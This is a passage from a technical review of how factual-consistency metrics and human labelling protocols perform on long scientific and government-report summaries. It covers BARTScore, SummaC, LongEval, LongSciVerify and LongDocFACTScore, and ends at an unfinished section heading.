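To see what each metric detects, Koh and colleagues left out one error type at a time and recomputed the correlation. If the correlation falls when entity errors are left out, the metric had been detecting them. The changes were all smaller than about 0.1 and depend on how often each error type occurs, so they are weak evidence at best.

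BARTScore and OpenIE did badly at detecting entity errors. Koh and colleagues suggest that BART assigns a high probability to a wrong entity if it appears in the source and is closely related to the right one. If an article discusses both type 1 and type 2 diabetes, for example, a summary sentence that names the wrong type will still score well. OpenIE matches statements by similarity of meaning, so it can match a statement about one type to a statement about the other.

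SummaC detected entity errors and information from outside the article well but detected faulty discourse links poorly, as did FactCC and QUAL. These metrics check one sentence or one question at a time. In the metformin example, a summary could mention the weight loss in one sentence and the fall in blood glucose in the next. The source would support each sentence well, and SummaC doesn't compare their order with the order in the source. BARTScore did better on such errors because it scores each word given the whole source and all the preceding summary text.

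Results on news seem to contradict this. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) tested BARTScore and two other metrics on FRANK and found that all three generally did worst on discourse errors. But that category includes both faulty links and coreference errors, and the latter are among the most frequent errors in FRANK's CNN/DailyMail summaries, so BARTScore may detect faulty links reasonably well but do poorly on pronoun errors.

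Entailment metrics sometimes give high scores to faulty sentences, across error types. Zhang and colleagues examined the scores of individual faulty sentences from arXiv, GovReport and FRANK, and found some close to the maximum of 1. Most of those they inspected differed from a source sentence only in a few tokens or in word order. Writing "six weeks" in place of "six months" is an error of this kind.

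Since BARTScore and SummaC miss different errors, Koh and colleagues tried combining them. They put the scores of fine-tuned BARTScore and SummaC on a common scale and averaged them. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.38 on arXiv and from 0.51 to 0.59 on GovReport. The size of the gain depends on how similar the two metrics are. If two metrics with equal spread have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the labels, and r₁₂ with each other, their average has a correlation of

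(r₁ + r₂) / √[ 2(1 + r₁₂) ]

Averaging two metrics at 0.32 gives 0.32 if they always agree (r₁₂ = 1) and 0.45 if they are unrelated (r₁₂ = 0). A result of 0.38 corresponds to r₁₂ of about 0.42, so the two metrics overlap only partly. The gain could arise because the metrics miss different errors, or because their random noise differs and partly cancels out in the average. The gain alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, but averaging helps in either case and takes little extra effort.

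### Subject matter apart from length

Koh and colleagues argue that metrics need training on the kind of text they will score. As their main evidence, they fine-tuned versions of BARTScore on different collections and compared each version's scores with the same human labels. One collection, BookSum, consists of literary works and their summaries.

| BARTScore fine-tuned on | Pearson, arXiv labels | Pearson, GovReport labels | Spearman, arXiv labels | Spearman, GovReport labels |
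| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| arXiv | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| PubMed | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GovReport | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| BookSum | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

(The paper gives two values for the untuned version's Pearson correlation on GovReport, 0.17 in its main comparison and 0.23 here, without explaining the difference.)

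The Pearson correlations on the arXiv labels hardly support the argument. Fine-tuning on scientific articles raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.32 or 0.34, but fine-tuning on government reports or literature raised it to 0.31. A difference of 0.01 to 0.03 on 204 summaries is noise. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning on long documents of any kind.

That general gain could come from adapting to long inputs. Koh and colleagues extended BART to 8,000 tokens for their summarisers by repeatedly copying the part that encodes each token's position, and they presumably did the same for BARTScore. Each fine-tuned version had days of training on text in this form, which the untuned version had never processed. Fine-tuning also trained BART to summarise long documents, which could help whatever their subject.

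Spearman's correlation supports the argument more strongly. It is 0.36 after fine-tuning on either scientific collection, 0.31 after BookSum and 0.21 after GovReport, which is below the 0.24 without fine-tuning. A few very bad summaries can dominate a Pearson correlation, so any fine-tuning on long documents may help BARTScore pick out the worst summaries, while scientific training may also help it order the rest.

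The largest effect in the table is on the GovReport labels, where fine-tuning on GovReport gave 0.51 and fine-tuning on arXiv only 0.19. Both versions were fine-tuned on long documents, so document length can't explain the gap, which is also too large to attribute easily to chance. Fine-tuning on PubMed gave 0.38, even though PubMed articles are no closer in subject to government reports than arXiv papers are. However, PubMed abstracts and GovReport summaries both copy longer runs of words from the source than arXiv abstracts do. Koh and colleagues' term "domain" therefore probably covers the style of the summaries as well as their topic.

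BARTScore fine-tuned on arXiv is essentially the same model as one of the twelve summarisers, BART with the first 8,000 tokens. It may therefore give higher scores to summaries that resemble its own output, including those from the other lead versions. Since lead summaries tended to contain fewer errors than oracle summaries, this could raise its correlation even if it detects errors no better. Calculating correlations within each summariser's output, as Pagnoni and colleagues recommend, would show whether this happens.

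The experiment with FEQA separates the effect of subject matter from that of length more cleanly. Koh and colleagues rebuilt the metric on SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and then trained it to answer questions using two general data sets, SQuAD and QuAC. Its correlation on arXiv rose from 0.06 to 0.22. FEQA works from an oracle summary of under 512 tokens, so a longer input is unlikely to explain the improvement. SciBERT's exposure to scientific vocabulary could plausibly improve its answers about a physics paper.

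The evidence is still weak. The gap of 0.16 is about 1.6 standard errors if the two versions' scores are uncorrelated, and about 2.3 if their correlation is 0.5. Koh and colleagues also do not report results for ordinary BERT with the same question-answering training, so some of the gain may come from that training. They do not report how the SciBERT version did on GovReport either, where a similar improvement would suggest that scientific vocabulary was not the reason for the gain.

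## LongEval: people checking PubMed summaries clause by clause

Human labels can test a metric only if the labels are sound, and the conflicting agreement figures for Koh and colleagues' arXiv labels show how hard that can be to tell. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied how reliable human labels of long summaries are and how people should produce them.

Krishna and colleagues began by surveying 162 papers, published between 2018 and 2022, that used data sets whose summaries average at least 150 words. PubMed and arXiv were the two most common sources. Of these papers, 101 had no human evaluation and another 17 had it only for short summaries, so 73% had no human evaluation of long ones. Of the remaining 44, only 2 released their raw labels. Several annotators judged each summary in 33 papers, but only 12 papers reported how well annotators agreed. When Krishna and colleagues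 asked other researchers for their PubMed labels, some had lost access to the labels and others cited compliance problems.

Reporting may have improved a little since then. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated long generated texts of many kinds. Of these, 46% gave a figure for agreement, compared with 27% (12 of 44) in the earlier survey. But by their count, human evaluation became less common at the EMNLP conference, falling from 55% of papers on long generated texts in 2023 to 41% in 2025.

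### One rating, or one judgement per clause

In 37 of the 44 papers, annotators judged each summary as a whole, for example by rating it on a scale. They judged smaller pieces in only 6, and none of the papers justified the choice. Krishna and colleagues therefore applied both protocols to the same 120 summaries. Some were summaries of PubMed articles, which average 3,092 words, and the others were summaries of science fiction stories, averaging 5,194 words, from the SQuALITY data set. Summaries in both sets average a little over 200 words. The PubMed summaries were the articles' own abstracts and the output of two models built for long inputs, LongT5 and BigBird-PEGASUS.

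Under the first protocol, three freelancers rated each PubMed summary from 0 to 5. The instructions suggested reading the article for 15 minutes and then spending five minutes on each of its three summaries. They also told raters to reject true statements that the source does not contain.

For the second protocol, Krishna and colleagues split every summary sentence at its conjunctions and punctuation marks, which mostly produces clauses. Three annotators then decided for each clause whether the source supports it. An annotator's score for the summary is the share of supported clauses:

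F = (1/|C|) Σ F_c

Here C is the set of clauses in the summary, and F_c is 1 if the annotator accepts clause c and 0 if not. Suppose a summary of the metformin trial has five clauses. The article reports mild nausea in a tenth of the patients and no change in blood pressure.

| Clause | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults with type 2 diabetes took metformin for six months, | 1 | 1 | 1 |
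| and their blood glucose fell. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Some of them lost weight, | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| their blood pressure fell, | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| and they tolerated the drug well. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The average score is 0.73, but under the strict definition of factual consistency, the false clause about blood pressure makes the whole summary inconsistent. Unlike a single rating, clause labels allow both calculations and show where the error is. The instructions for the 0-to-5 scale described the top rating as "most or all of the summary is correct", so a summary with one false clause could score the same as a perfect one.

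The formula gives every clause the same weight, so a false conclusion lowers the score no more than a false detail. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that clauses about the patients, treatment and outcome might deserve more weight in medical summaries.

### How far the annotators differed

The table shows how much the three annotators' scores for the same summary differed, as an average standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

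| Summaries | One rating per summary | Clause by clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

For the last row, Krishna and colleagues prevented the models from copying long phrases. Clause labels still had the smaller spread, but the gain was about half as large, probably because reworded statements are harder to check.

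Part of the gain comes from how the scores are calculated. One step on a 0-to-5 scale is 20 points. Krishna and colleagues count two or three clauses in a 24-word summary, so a 200-word summary has about 20, and a disagreement over one of them moves the score by only 5 points. Disagreements over different clauses also partly cancel out. All three annotators agreed on 74% of the PubMed clauses, so any two of them disagreed on about 17%. If those disagreements were independent, each annotator's score for a 20-clause summary would vary by about √(0.17/40) = 0.065, or 6.5 points, close to the 7.3 in the table. The scores are therefore fairly stable even though annotators disagree on many individual clauses, for which Fleiss' kappa was only 0.53 on PubMed, against 0.74 on the stories.

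A smaller spread would be no advantage if clause scores just covered less of the scale. To test whether the clause labels are also more useful, Krishna and colleagues correlated them with the scores of several automatic metrics, including ROUGE and BARTScore. They repeated the calculation many times, each time randomly drawing the annotators for every summary with replacement. On PubMed, the 95% confidence intervals for Pearson's correlation were on average 0.15 wide with clause labels and 0.35 wide with whole-summary ratings. Correlation does not depend on how much of the scale people use, so a narrower range of scores does not explain this improvement. However, the intervals reflect only the choice of annotators, because the articles were the same in every repetition. A different set of articles could shift the correlations much more.

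Different people applied the two protocols to the PubMed summaries, which weakens the comparison. The three who rated whole summaries had extensive experience of reading research papers, and two held PhDs in biomedical fields. The three who labelled clauses came from the group of six who had labelled the stories. Degrees in that group were most commonly in English, creative writing or education, though these three also had experience of reading biomedical articles. They also worked with automatic highlights in the source. Both groups ranked the summarisers in the same order, so the choice of protocol probably matters little for comparing systems. But the clause annotators may have agreed with one another while missing errors that a biomedical researcher would have noticed.

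The annotators' skill can matter more than the protocol. Krishna and colleagues tested candidate annotators on story clauses, including some that the researchers had made false. Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk got 62% right (kappa 0.15), while freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right (kappa 0.71).

### High agreement with missed errors

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) show that careful annotators can agree and still miss many errors. They followed Krishna and colleagues' advice and had three freelancers judge 96 summaries of short stories sentence by sentence. Kappa was 0.85, which researchers would normally take as proof of good labels. Three of the researchers then checked the summaries and discussed every disagreement. A third group judged the summaries after reading possible errors suggested by GPT-4, and the researchers threw out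 the false alarms. Altogether, 60 of the 96 summaries contained an error, and the sentence-by-sentence labels had identified only 35 of them.

The missed errors mostly involved small details and subtle changes of meaning. The share of missed errors may be lower for PubMed, because research articles rely less than stories on hints and double meanings. But people checking a PubMed summary can also easily miss that it dropped a condition from a result.

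It is also not entirely clear what people mean when they give a whole summary a single yes or no. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators accept a summary if most of it is right. To test this, they had five language models score every sentence in four collections of labelled summaries. The annotators' labels should match the lowest sentence score best if one wrong sentence is enough for them to reject a summary, and match the average better if they judge by overall impression.

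The average matched better than the lowest score for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two. One false alarm by a model distorts the lowest score but hardly changes the average, so the researchers also checked a sample of sentences by hand and found the models accurate enough for the comparison.

The evidence for scientific articles is weaker. DiverSumm, one of the two collections with mixed results, includes 146 arXiv summaries from Koh and colleagues' set. Koh's labellers judged those summaries sentence by sentence, which may be why there was less sign of averaging.

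The same tendency appeared within sentences. Annotators had accepted a sentence describing a disease as a "rare autosomal recessive disorder", although the source never calls it rare. Krishna and colleagues' method could also miss this, because it splits sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which would leave "rare" inside an otherwise correct clause.

### Labelling only some of the clauses

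In a separate experiment on stories, annotators needed a median of 41 seconds to check each clause, or about 14 minutes for a 20-clause summary. To save time, Krishna and colleagues tested whether checking only a random sample of clauses would give similar scores. From the complete labels, they kept those for between 10% and 90% of the clauses in each summary and compared the resulting scores with the full ones. They drew a different sample for each of the three annotators, which gave more accurate scores than using the same clauses for all three.

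Scores based on half of the clauses had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores. Some correlation is guaranteed because the partial labels are a subset of the full ones. If all the summaries were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, tau would still be about 0.5 for one annotator, and it could reach about 0.67 for the average of three annotators with different samples. The measured values are clearly higher, so half of the clauses preserve most of the ranking.

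Checking fewer clauses increased the spread between annotators by 30–40%. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, the PubMed scores varied more than whole-summary ratings did, so labelling clauses no longer had an advantage. No annotator actually worked under the reduced load, and one who checks only ten clauses may get to know the article less well and make more mistakes.

Partial labelling works badly for summaries with very few errors. Suppose only one clause out of 20 is false, and each of three annotators checks a random half. The chance that all three miss the false clause is 1/8. Even if they correctly judge every clause they check, half the time fewer than two of them will have checked the false one, so there is no majority to reject it.

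Krishna and colleagues mentioned this limit but did not test it, because they thought current summarisers made plenty of errors. Their PubMed data support this, since the kappa and the share of unanimous clauses imply that the annotators rejected about a quarter of all clauses.

Newer models make far fewer errors. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful, although the source texts were short passages. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 54% of ten-sentence summaries would have no error and 34% would have exactly one. Annotators would mainly have to tell these two groups apart, and checking only part of each summary is least suited to that. On average across the models tested, about another 9% of sentences followed from the source only with outside knowledge. Annotators who can answer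 only yes or no may well disagree on those.

Agreement is also harder to interpret when errors are rare. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) reports low kappa values for PubMed summaries because so few sentences contained errors. If 6% of sentences are unsupported, two annotators who agree on 95% of sentences have a kappa of only 0.56. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported sentences, the same agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.90.

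### Highlighting the evidence

To check a clause, an annotator has to find the relevant passage among thousands of words. Earlier work on news had recommended highlighting likely passages automatically. Krishna and colleagues tested whether this highlighting helps with long documents, but only on SQuALITY stories.

To choose a program for finding the passages, LongEval first marked the source sentences that best supported each of 125 clauses from human-written summaries, then tested eight programs against those choices. The best was SuperPAL, a model that links statements in a summary to statements in its source. It placed the right sentence among its top three 61% of the time, compared with 47% for the next best program, 31% for ROUGE-1 and 22% for SummaC's entailment model. Since SummaC scores a summary sentence by its best-matching source sentence, its scores on text like this may often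 rest on a sentence that a person would not choose as evidence.

For the main test, Krishna and colleagues made 50 clauses false by swapping names or adding negations, and left another 50 unchanged. They also adjusted the text around each false clause so that the summary would not contradict itself. Annotators judged the clauses with no highlights, with up to five highlights from SuperPAL, or with passages the researchers had picked by hand.

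| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Picked by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Even the hand-picked passages did not improve accuracy, so SuperPAL's mistakes can't be the only reason its highlights failed to help. Highlights did save time on the first few clauses, but after that annotators knew the story well enough to find the evidence themselves.

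With 100 clauses, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the experiment can rule out only a large effect. The task may also have been too easy to show a benefit. Someone who has read the story will usually notice a swapped name, and an accuracy of 93% left little room to improve.

For PubMed, the only evidence on whether SuperPAL's highlights help is the annotators' opinions. Krishna and colleagues questioned five people who had used the highlights while labelling clauses. Four found them useful sometimes, and one found them useful in general. The annotators described the PubMed highlights as less accurate than those for the stories. Numbers caused many problems because the highlighted text rarely supported them, or it contained the wrong symbol, such as "=" instead of ">". Abbreviations and acronyms also made the context harder to follow.

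One annotator said the highlights and summaries mixed up similar things from different parts of the source, and that this happened in PubMed when an article discussed other papers. In the metformin article, for example, a highlighted sentence about an earlier trial could seem to support the false claim that blood pressure fell in the new trial.

Highlights were also less useful when a clause was unsupported. One supporting passage is enough to accept a clause, but to reject it, the annotator has to make sure no passage in the article supports it. Most of the annotators used keyword searches for this, and almost all said they needed to read the whole document first. People who receive only a few retrieved passages can't search or read the whole article, so they may reject correct statements because the evidence is in a part they weren't shown.

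People can still make this mistake with the whole text if they search it carelessly. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers often marked too much text as wrong. The researchers suspect that the workers assumed a piece of information was an error when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source.

### Copying and the score of human abstracts

Under clause labelling, LongT5's PubMed summaries scored as more faithful than the abstracts written by the articles' authors. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to copying. In LongT5's summaries, 87% of the pairs of adjacent words also occur in the article, compared with 74% for BigBird-PEGASUS and 54% for the human abstracts. An article nearly always supports a sentence copied from it word for word, unless the sentence depends on context the summary leaves out.

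For half of the generated summaries, Krishna and colleagues stopped the models from copying any run of six words, which reduced the overlap to about 54%. The human abstracts then scored higher than LongT5's summaries. This fits their explanation, but the block may also have caused errors. A model that starts copying a phrase must change the wording by the sixth word, even in the middle of a statistical result or definition where no other wording is accurate.

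Some of the human abstracts' lower scores may also reflect real inconsistencies with the articles. Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017), in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, collected studies of how well biomedical abstracts match the papers they describe. In one study of six general medical journals, between 18% and 68% of abstracts gave data that differed from the article or did not appear in it. The annotators may also have had to reject correct numbers because the PubMed data set leaves out the articles' tables. A human abstract therefore can't be assumed to be perfectly consistent with the article text in the data set.

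The link between copying and faithfulness also appears in shorter texts. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted training examples into four groups by how much the summaries copied, fine-tuned BART on each group separately, and had crowd workers judge the output. On news headlines, the share of summary words that came from the source rose from 50% for the group with the least copying to 87% for the group with the most, and the share of "faithful" judgements rose from 72% to 89%. On how-to articles, that second share rose from 68% to 91%.

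The scores of FactCC and two other metrics also rose with copying. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) reports the same relation between copying and faithfulness metrics for long scientific summaries.

Copying can therefore make a metric look better than it is, as it did for ROUGE-3 on SummEval. Ladhak and colleagues propose comparing each summariser with a control model that copies equally often. By that standard, two published methods for making summaries more faithful had improved faithfulness mainly by copying more.

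Krishna and colleagues' PubMed summaries with copying blocked come close to a fair test of metrics, because the models' summaries and the human abstracts share about the same proportion of word pairs with the source. But annotators disagreed more about these summaries than about the ones with free copying, with a spread of 9.3 points against 7.3, so the labels are noisier.

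## LongSciVerify: experts label summaries against retrieved passages

Almost all of LongEval's annotators said they had to read the whole article before judging a summary. For LongSciVerify, Bishop and colleagues instead used a program to find the two passages in the article most similar to a summary sentence. Clinicians and science graduates then decided from those passages alone whether the sentence was supported. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) describes LongSciVerify and LongEval as two of the only data sets with human consistency labels for long documents.

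Bishop and colleagues presented the collection at LREC-COLING in May 2024, together with a metric called LongDocFACTScore. The metric searches the article in much the same way before scoring a sentence. It ranked LongSciVerify's summaries much better than older metrics did, but its advantage nearly disappeared on LongEval's PubMed summaries. One possible reason is that the LongSciVerify labels and the metric rely on the same kind of search.

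### Ninety summaries and six annotators

Bishop and colleagues drew 15 articles at random from PubMed and 15 from arXiv. Three programs summarised each article, producing 90 different summaries. The paper reports 270 because it counts each annotator's copy separately. It likewise counts LongEval's 40 machine-written PubMed summaries as 120.

All three programs can use text from anywhere in an article. DANCER splits the article into sections by keywords, summarises each section with PEGASUS and joins the results. The second program, written by Bishop and colleagues, works similarly but uses LED, a summariser built on Longformer. It also begins each part of the summary with a label such as "results:". The third picks out important sentences from the whole article and rewrites them with LED. These summaries should therefore be harder for metrics that truncate the article than those of Koh and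 colleagues, because half of the summarisers in that study received only the beginning of the document.

Six colleagues of the researchers volunteered as annotators, three for each source. The PubMed annotators were clinicians or in their final years of medical training. The arXiv annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in a physical science, though not necessarily in physics, the subject of most of the sampled papers. None knew which program had produced which summary.

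The annotators received three randomly chosen sentences from each summary, each paired with two snippets of one to three sentences from the article. They marked a sentence "not entailed" if they found any factual inconsistency in it. The summary's score is the average of the nine decisions, three from each annotator. Bishop and colleagues used SummEval's definition of consistency but also asked annotators to penalise redundancy. A summary that repeats a true statement is still consistent, so the labels may reflect redundancy as well as consistency.

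Krippendorff's alpha for the sentence labels was 0.76 on one source and 0.54 on the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which source had the higher value. Its table gives 0.76 for arXiv, but in the text Bishop and colleagues describe agreement on arXiv as the lower of the two, suggest noisy data and specialised subjects as reasons, and later choose PubMed for closer analysis because of its higher agreement. The table's column headings may be swapped.

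LongSciVerify's design makes it easier for annotators to agree. Annotators who have a whole article can disagree because one finds the relevant passage and another misses it. LongSciVerify's annotators all had the same two snippets, so they could agree with one another even when the snippets were misleading.

Three sentences are also a small sample. By Zhong and Litman's count, the summaries average 8.6 sentences for PubMed and 7.3 for arXiv, so the labels cover 35% to 41% of a summary. Bishop and colleagues justify this with the finding of Krishna and colleagues that partial labels preserve most of the ranking. But in that experiment each annotator's sample was different. Three annotators with three sentences each could have covered a nine-sentence summary completely, whereas here all three skipped the same six sentences. If three of the nine sentences are unsupported, the chance that the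 sample contains none of them is

(6/9) × (5/8) × (4/7) = 0.24

so about a quarter of such summaries would get a perfect score even from annotators who never made a mistake.

### A percentage from another study

Bishop and colleagues print one annotator's labels for a summary of a PubMed article, and one of these labels shows what can go wrong without the full text. In the article, *The FimH Gene in Uropathogenic Escherichia coli Strains Isolated From Patients*, Hojati, Zamanzad and colleagues (2015) tested 140 isolates (bacterial samples grown from patients with urinary tract infections) from two hospitals in Shahrekord, Iran, for fimH, a gene that helps the bacteria attach to the urinary tract. They found it in 130 isolates, or 92.8%. Their discussion section compares this rate with those of earlier studies, one of which found the gene in 98% of E. coli strains from patients with these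 infections.

The table paraphrases the three sentences that the annotator judged. UPEC stands for uropathogenic E. coli, the strains that cause urinary infections.

| Summary sentence | What the two snippets contain | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gene was present in UPEC from hospital patients and outpatients. | almost the same sentence, from the introduction | entailed |
| The gene was present in 98% of the E. coli isolates from urinary infections. | rates from three earlier studies | entailed |
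| The researchers evaluated the "virulence" of the gene in patients "with UPEC". | the study's aim, which was to detect the gene | not entailed |

The second label is defensible given the question the annotator had to answer, because one snippet does report a rate of 98% for E. coli from patients with urinary infections. But the sentence appears under the heading "results" in the summary, so a reader will take it as a finding of this study. Hojati and colleagues found 92.8%, so the sentence is wrong as a summary of their article.

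Neither snippet contained the study's own figure. Both came from the discussion, because sentences about the share of isolates with fimH are very similar from one study to another. The sentence with the 98% begins with "in another study", but the names of the cited researchers are missing, which makes it easier to overlook that the result is someone else's.

An annotator who had read the whole summary could also have noticed the problem without opening the article, because the summary gives the rate as 92.8% just before giving it as 98%.

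If the annotator had rejected the sentence, the summary's score from that annotator would have fallen from 2/3 to 1/3. Because each summary has only three sentences, one label can change its ranking substantially.

The summaries of this article contain other errors, and whether the labels reflect them depends on which sentences the program happened to draw. One summary expands "UPEC", which refers to bacteria, to "urothelial epithelial cells", which are cells of the patient. Another gives the number of strains collected as 106, a figure that does not appear in the article. The summary with the 98% gives the number of isolates studied as 130, but the researchers studied 140 and found the gene in 130.

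One printed example can't show how common such labels are. But discussion sections routinely compare an article's results with earlier ones in nearly the same words, and LongEval's annotators had complained that the PubMed highlights mixed up the two. Searching by similarity is also unreliable in general. When Krishna and colleagues tested programs for finding evidence in science fiction stories, one that compares sentence embeddings (explained below) had the right sentence among its top three only 37% of the time. The search should work better on PubMed summaries, which copy much more from their sources than the story summaries do.

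### Scoring a summary by retrieval

LongDocFACTScore is a procedure for applying a metric made for short texts to a long document. Bishop and colleagues combined it with BARTScore. It is an example of retrieval-based scoring, which means checking each summary sentence only against the source passages most similar to it. The program works as follows:

1. It splits the article and the summary into sentences and computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, produced by a language model in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
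2. It compares each summary sentence with every sentence of the article by cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b this is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It selects the three most similar article sentences and joins each with the sentence before it and the sentence after it to form a snippet.
4. It computes BARTScore for the summary sentence given each snippet and keeps the highest of the three scores.
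5. It averages these highest scores over all the sentences in the summary.

With J summary sentences s₁, …, s_J, and with dⱼₖ for the k-th snippet retrieved for sentence sⱼ, the score is

LongDocFACTScore = (1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ BARTScore(sⱼ | dⱼₖ), where k = 1, 2, 3

Suppose the article on the metformin trial reports that blood pressure did not change, while its discussion mentions an earlier trial in which blood pressure fell. A three-sentence summary might get these invented scores:

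| Summary sentence | Snippet 1 | Snippet 2 | Snippet 3 | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults with type 2 diabetes took metformin for six months. | −0.8 | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Their blood glucose fell. | −1.4 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Their blood pressure fell. | −1.3 | −2.4 | −2.7 | −1.3 |

The summary's score is the mean of the last column, −1.0. The third sentence is false, and snippet 2, from the results, contradicts it. But the program keeps only the highest score, which comes from snippet 1, a passage in the discussion that describes the earlier trial. Without snippet 1, the third sentence would score −2.4 and the whole summary −1.37.

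The metric would probably make the same error on the fimH sentence. The sentence nearly copies one from the discussion, so the search should find that passage and BARTScore should give the sentence a high score. That score would match the annotator's label and raise the measured correlation, even though the sentence misreports the article.

Keeping only the highest snippet score can also penalise a correct sentence whose evidence is spread over several snippets, because the metric scores each snippet separately, while annotators could combine them.

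Mujahid and colleagues later applied the same procedure to six metrics and made the number of neighbouring sentences adjustable. The search works with any metric that compares a sentence with a short passage, not only BARTScore.

### How many passages the metric needs

Bishop and colleagues varied the number of article sentences they selected for each summary sentence. The table gives Kendall's tau with the human scores for PubMed and arXiv combined. The combined figures match the averages of the PubMed and arXiv correlations where the paper also reports those separately.

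| Method | Tau |
| --- | --- |
| BARTScore on the truncated article | 0.440 |
| LongDocFACTScore, 1 article sentence | 0.605 |
| 3 sentences | 0.610 |
| 5 sentences | 0.600 |
| 11 sentences | 0.590 |
| every sentence in the article | 0.575 |

Scoring every passage in the article, without any search, gives 0.575, which accounts for most of the improvement over truncated BARTScore. Search therefore adds at most 0.035, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The slight decline with more passages may reflect accidental high scores, but these data can't confirm it.

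Adding neighbouring sentences made just as little difference. Tau was 0.605 with the selected sentence alone, 0.610 with one neighbour on each side and 0.595 with a wider choice of neighbours. Bishop and colleagues chose their settings on the same 90 summaries that they used for their main results. This would normally inflate those results, but the effect must be slight because the differences between settings are so small.

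Unlike truncated BARTScore, LongDocFACTScore covers the whole article and scores one sentence at a time against a short passage. Truncation hardly matters for CNN/DailyMail news stories, and there the two metrics had almost identical Pearson correlations with the QAGS labels, at 0.65 for LongDocFACTScore and 0.66 for BARTScore. On XSum, both correlations were close to zero. Cutting the text into short passages therefore brought no benefit by itself, which suggests that the gain on scientific articles comes from the text that truncation removes. Running LongDocFACTScore on only the first 1,024 tokens of the scientific articles would test this.

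The search saves time. For an average PubMed article and its summary, scoring every combination of sentences requires 124 × 9 = 1,116 runs of BARTScore. Using three snippets per summary sentence reduces this to 27. The table shows how long each method took on fifteen PubMed samples with one graphics card.

| Method | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| BARTScore, truncated | 1 |
| LongDocFACTScore, 3 snippets | 8 |
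| FactCC | 24 |
| LongDocFACTScore, every sentence | 134 |
| QuestEval | 160 |

Skipping the similarity calculation, which serves no purpose if the program scores every sentence anyway, reduced the 134 seconds only to 125.

### Agreement with the experts' labels

Bishop and colleagues compared eight metrics with their own labels and with LongEval's PubMed labels. None of the metrics used a human-written summary, so ROUGE compared the summary directly with the article. BERTScore is similar to ROUGE but matches words by the similarity of their embeddings, so synonyms can count as matches. The figures are Kendall's tau.

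| Metric | LongSciVerify, PubMed | LongSciVerify, arXiv | LongEval, PubMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| QuestEval | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| BARTScore | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.61 means that LongDocFACTScore ordered about 80% of LongSciVerify's pairs the same way people did. BARTScore matched people on 70% of pairs for PubMed and 75% for arXiv, and FactCC did no better than chance.

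BARTScore's 0.49 on arXiv is odd because the summaries drew on the whole article, so truncation must have cut off the evidence for most of their sentences. The metric also did better on arXiv than on PubMed, where truncation removes less.

BARTScore may have been detecting bad writing. It gives garbled or repetitive text a low score whatever the source, and the weaker summaries in this collection contain plenty of both. The summary with the 98%, for example, states that figure twice in slightly different words. If garbled summaries also contain more factual errors, BARTScore can rank them correctly even if it doesn't measure whether their facts match the source. Annotators who followed the instruction to penalise redundancy would have strengthened this effect.

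Differences between the three summarisers could contribute too. Each source has 45 summaries, which form 990 pairs, 675 of them between summaries from different programs. A metric that scored summaries by their program's style, and ranked the programs as people do, could reach a tau of 675/990 = 0.68 even if it ordered each program's own summaries at random. This is an extreme case, because every summary from one program would have to be better than every summary from the next. But the programs have recognisable styles (one prints section labels), and neither Bishop and colleagues nor Koh and colleagues correct for them.

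Bishop and colleagues used the published version of FactCC, which has a limit of 512 tokens. It did worse on LongSciVerify than the version retrained for long inputs did on Koh and colleagues' arXiv labels. The two results come from different summaries and labels, but they are consistent with the idea that truncating long articles seriously harms FactCC's performance.

The same comparison for BARTScore gives the opposite result. Koh's version without fine-tuning reached only 0.25 on arXiv, although it could use much more of the article. One reason may be that it wasn't trained on long inputs. The labels may also matter, because Koh's annotators worked from the documents rather than from two snippets per sentence.

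### Why the correlation fell on LongEval's labels

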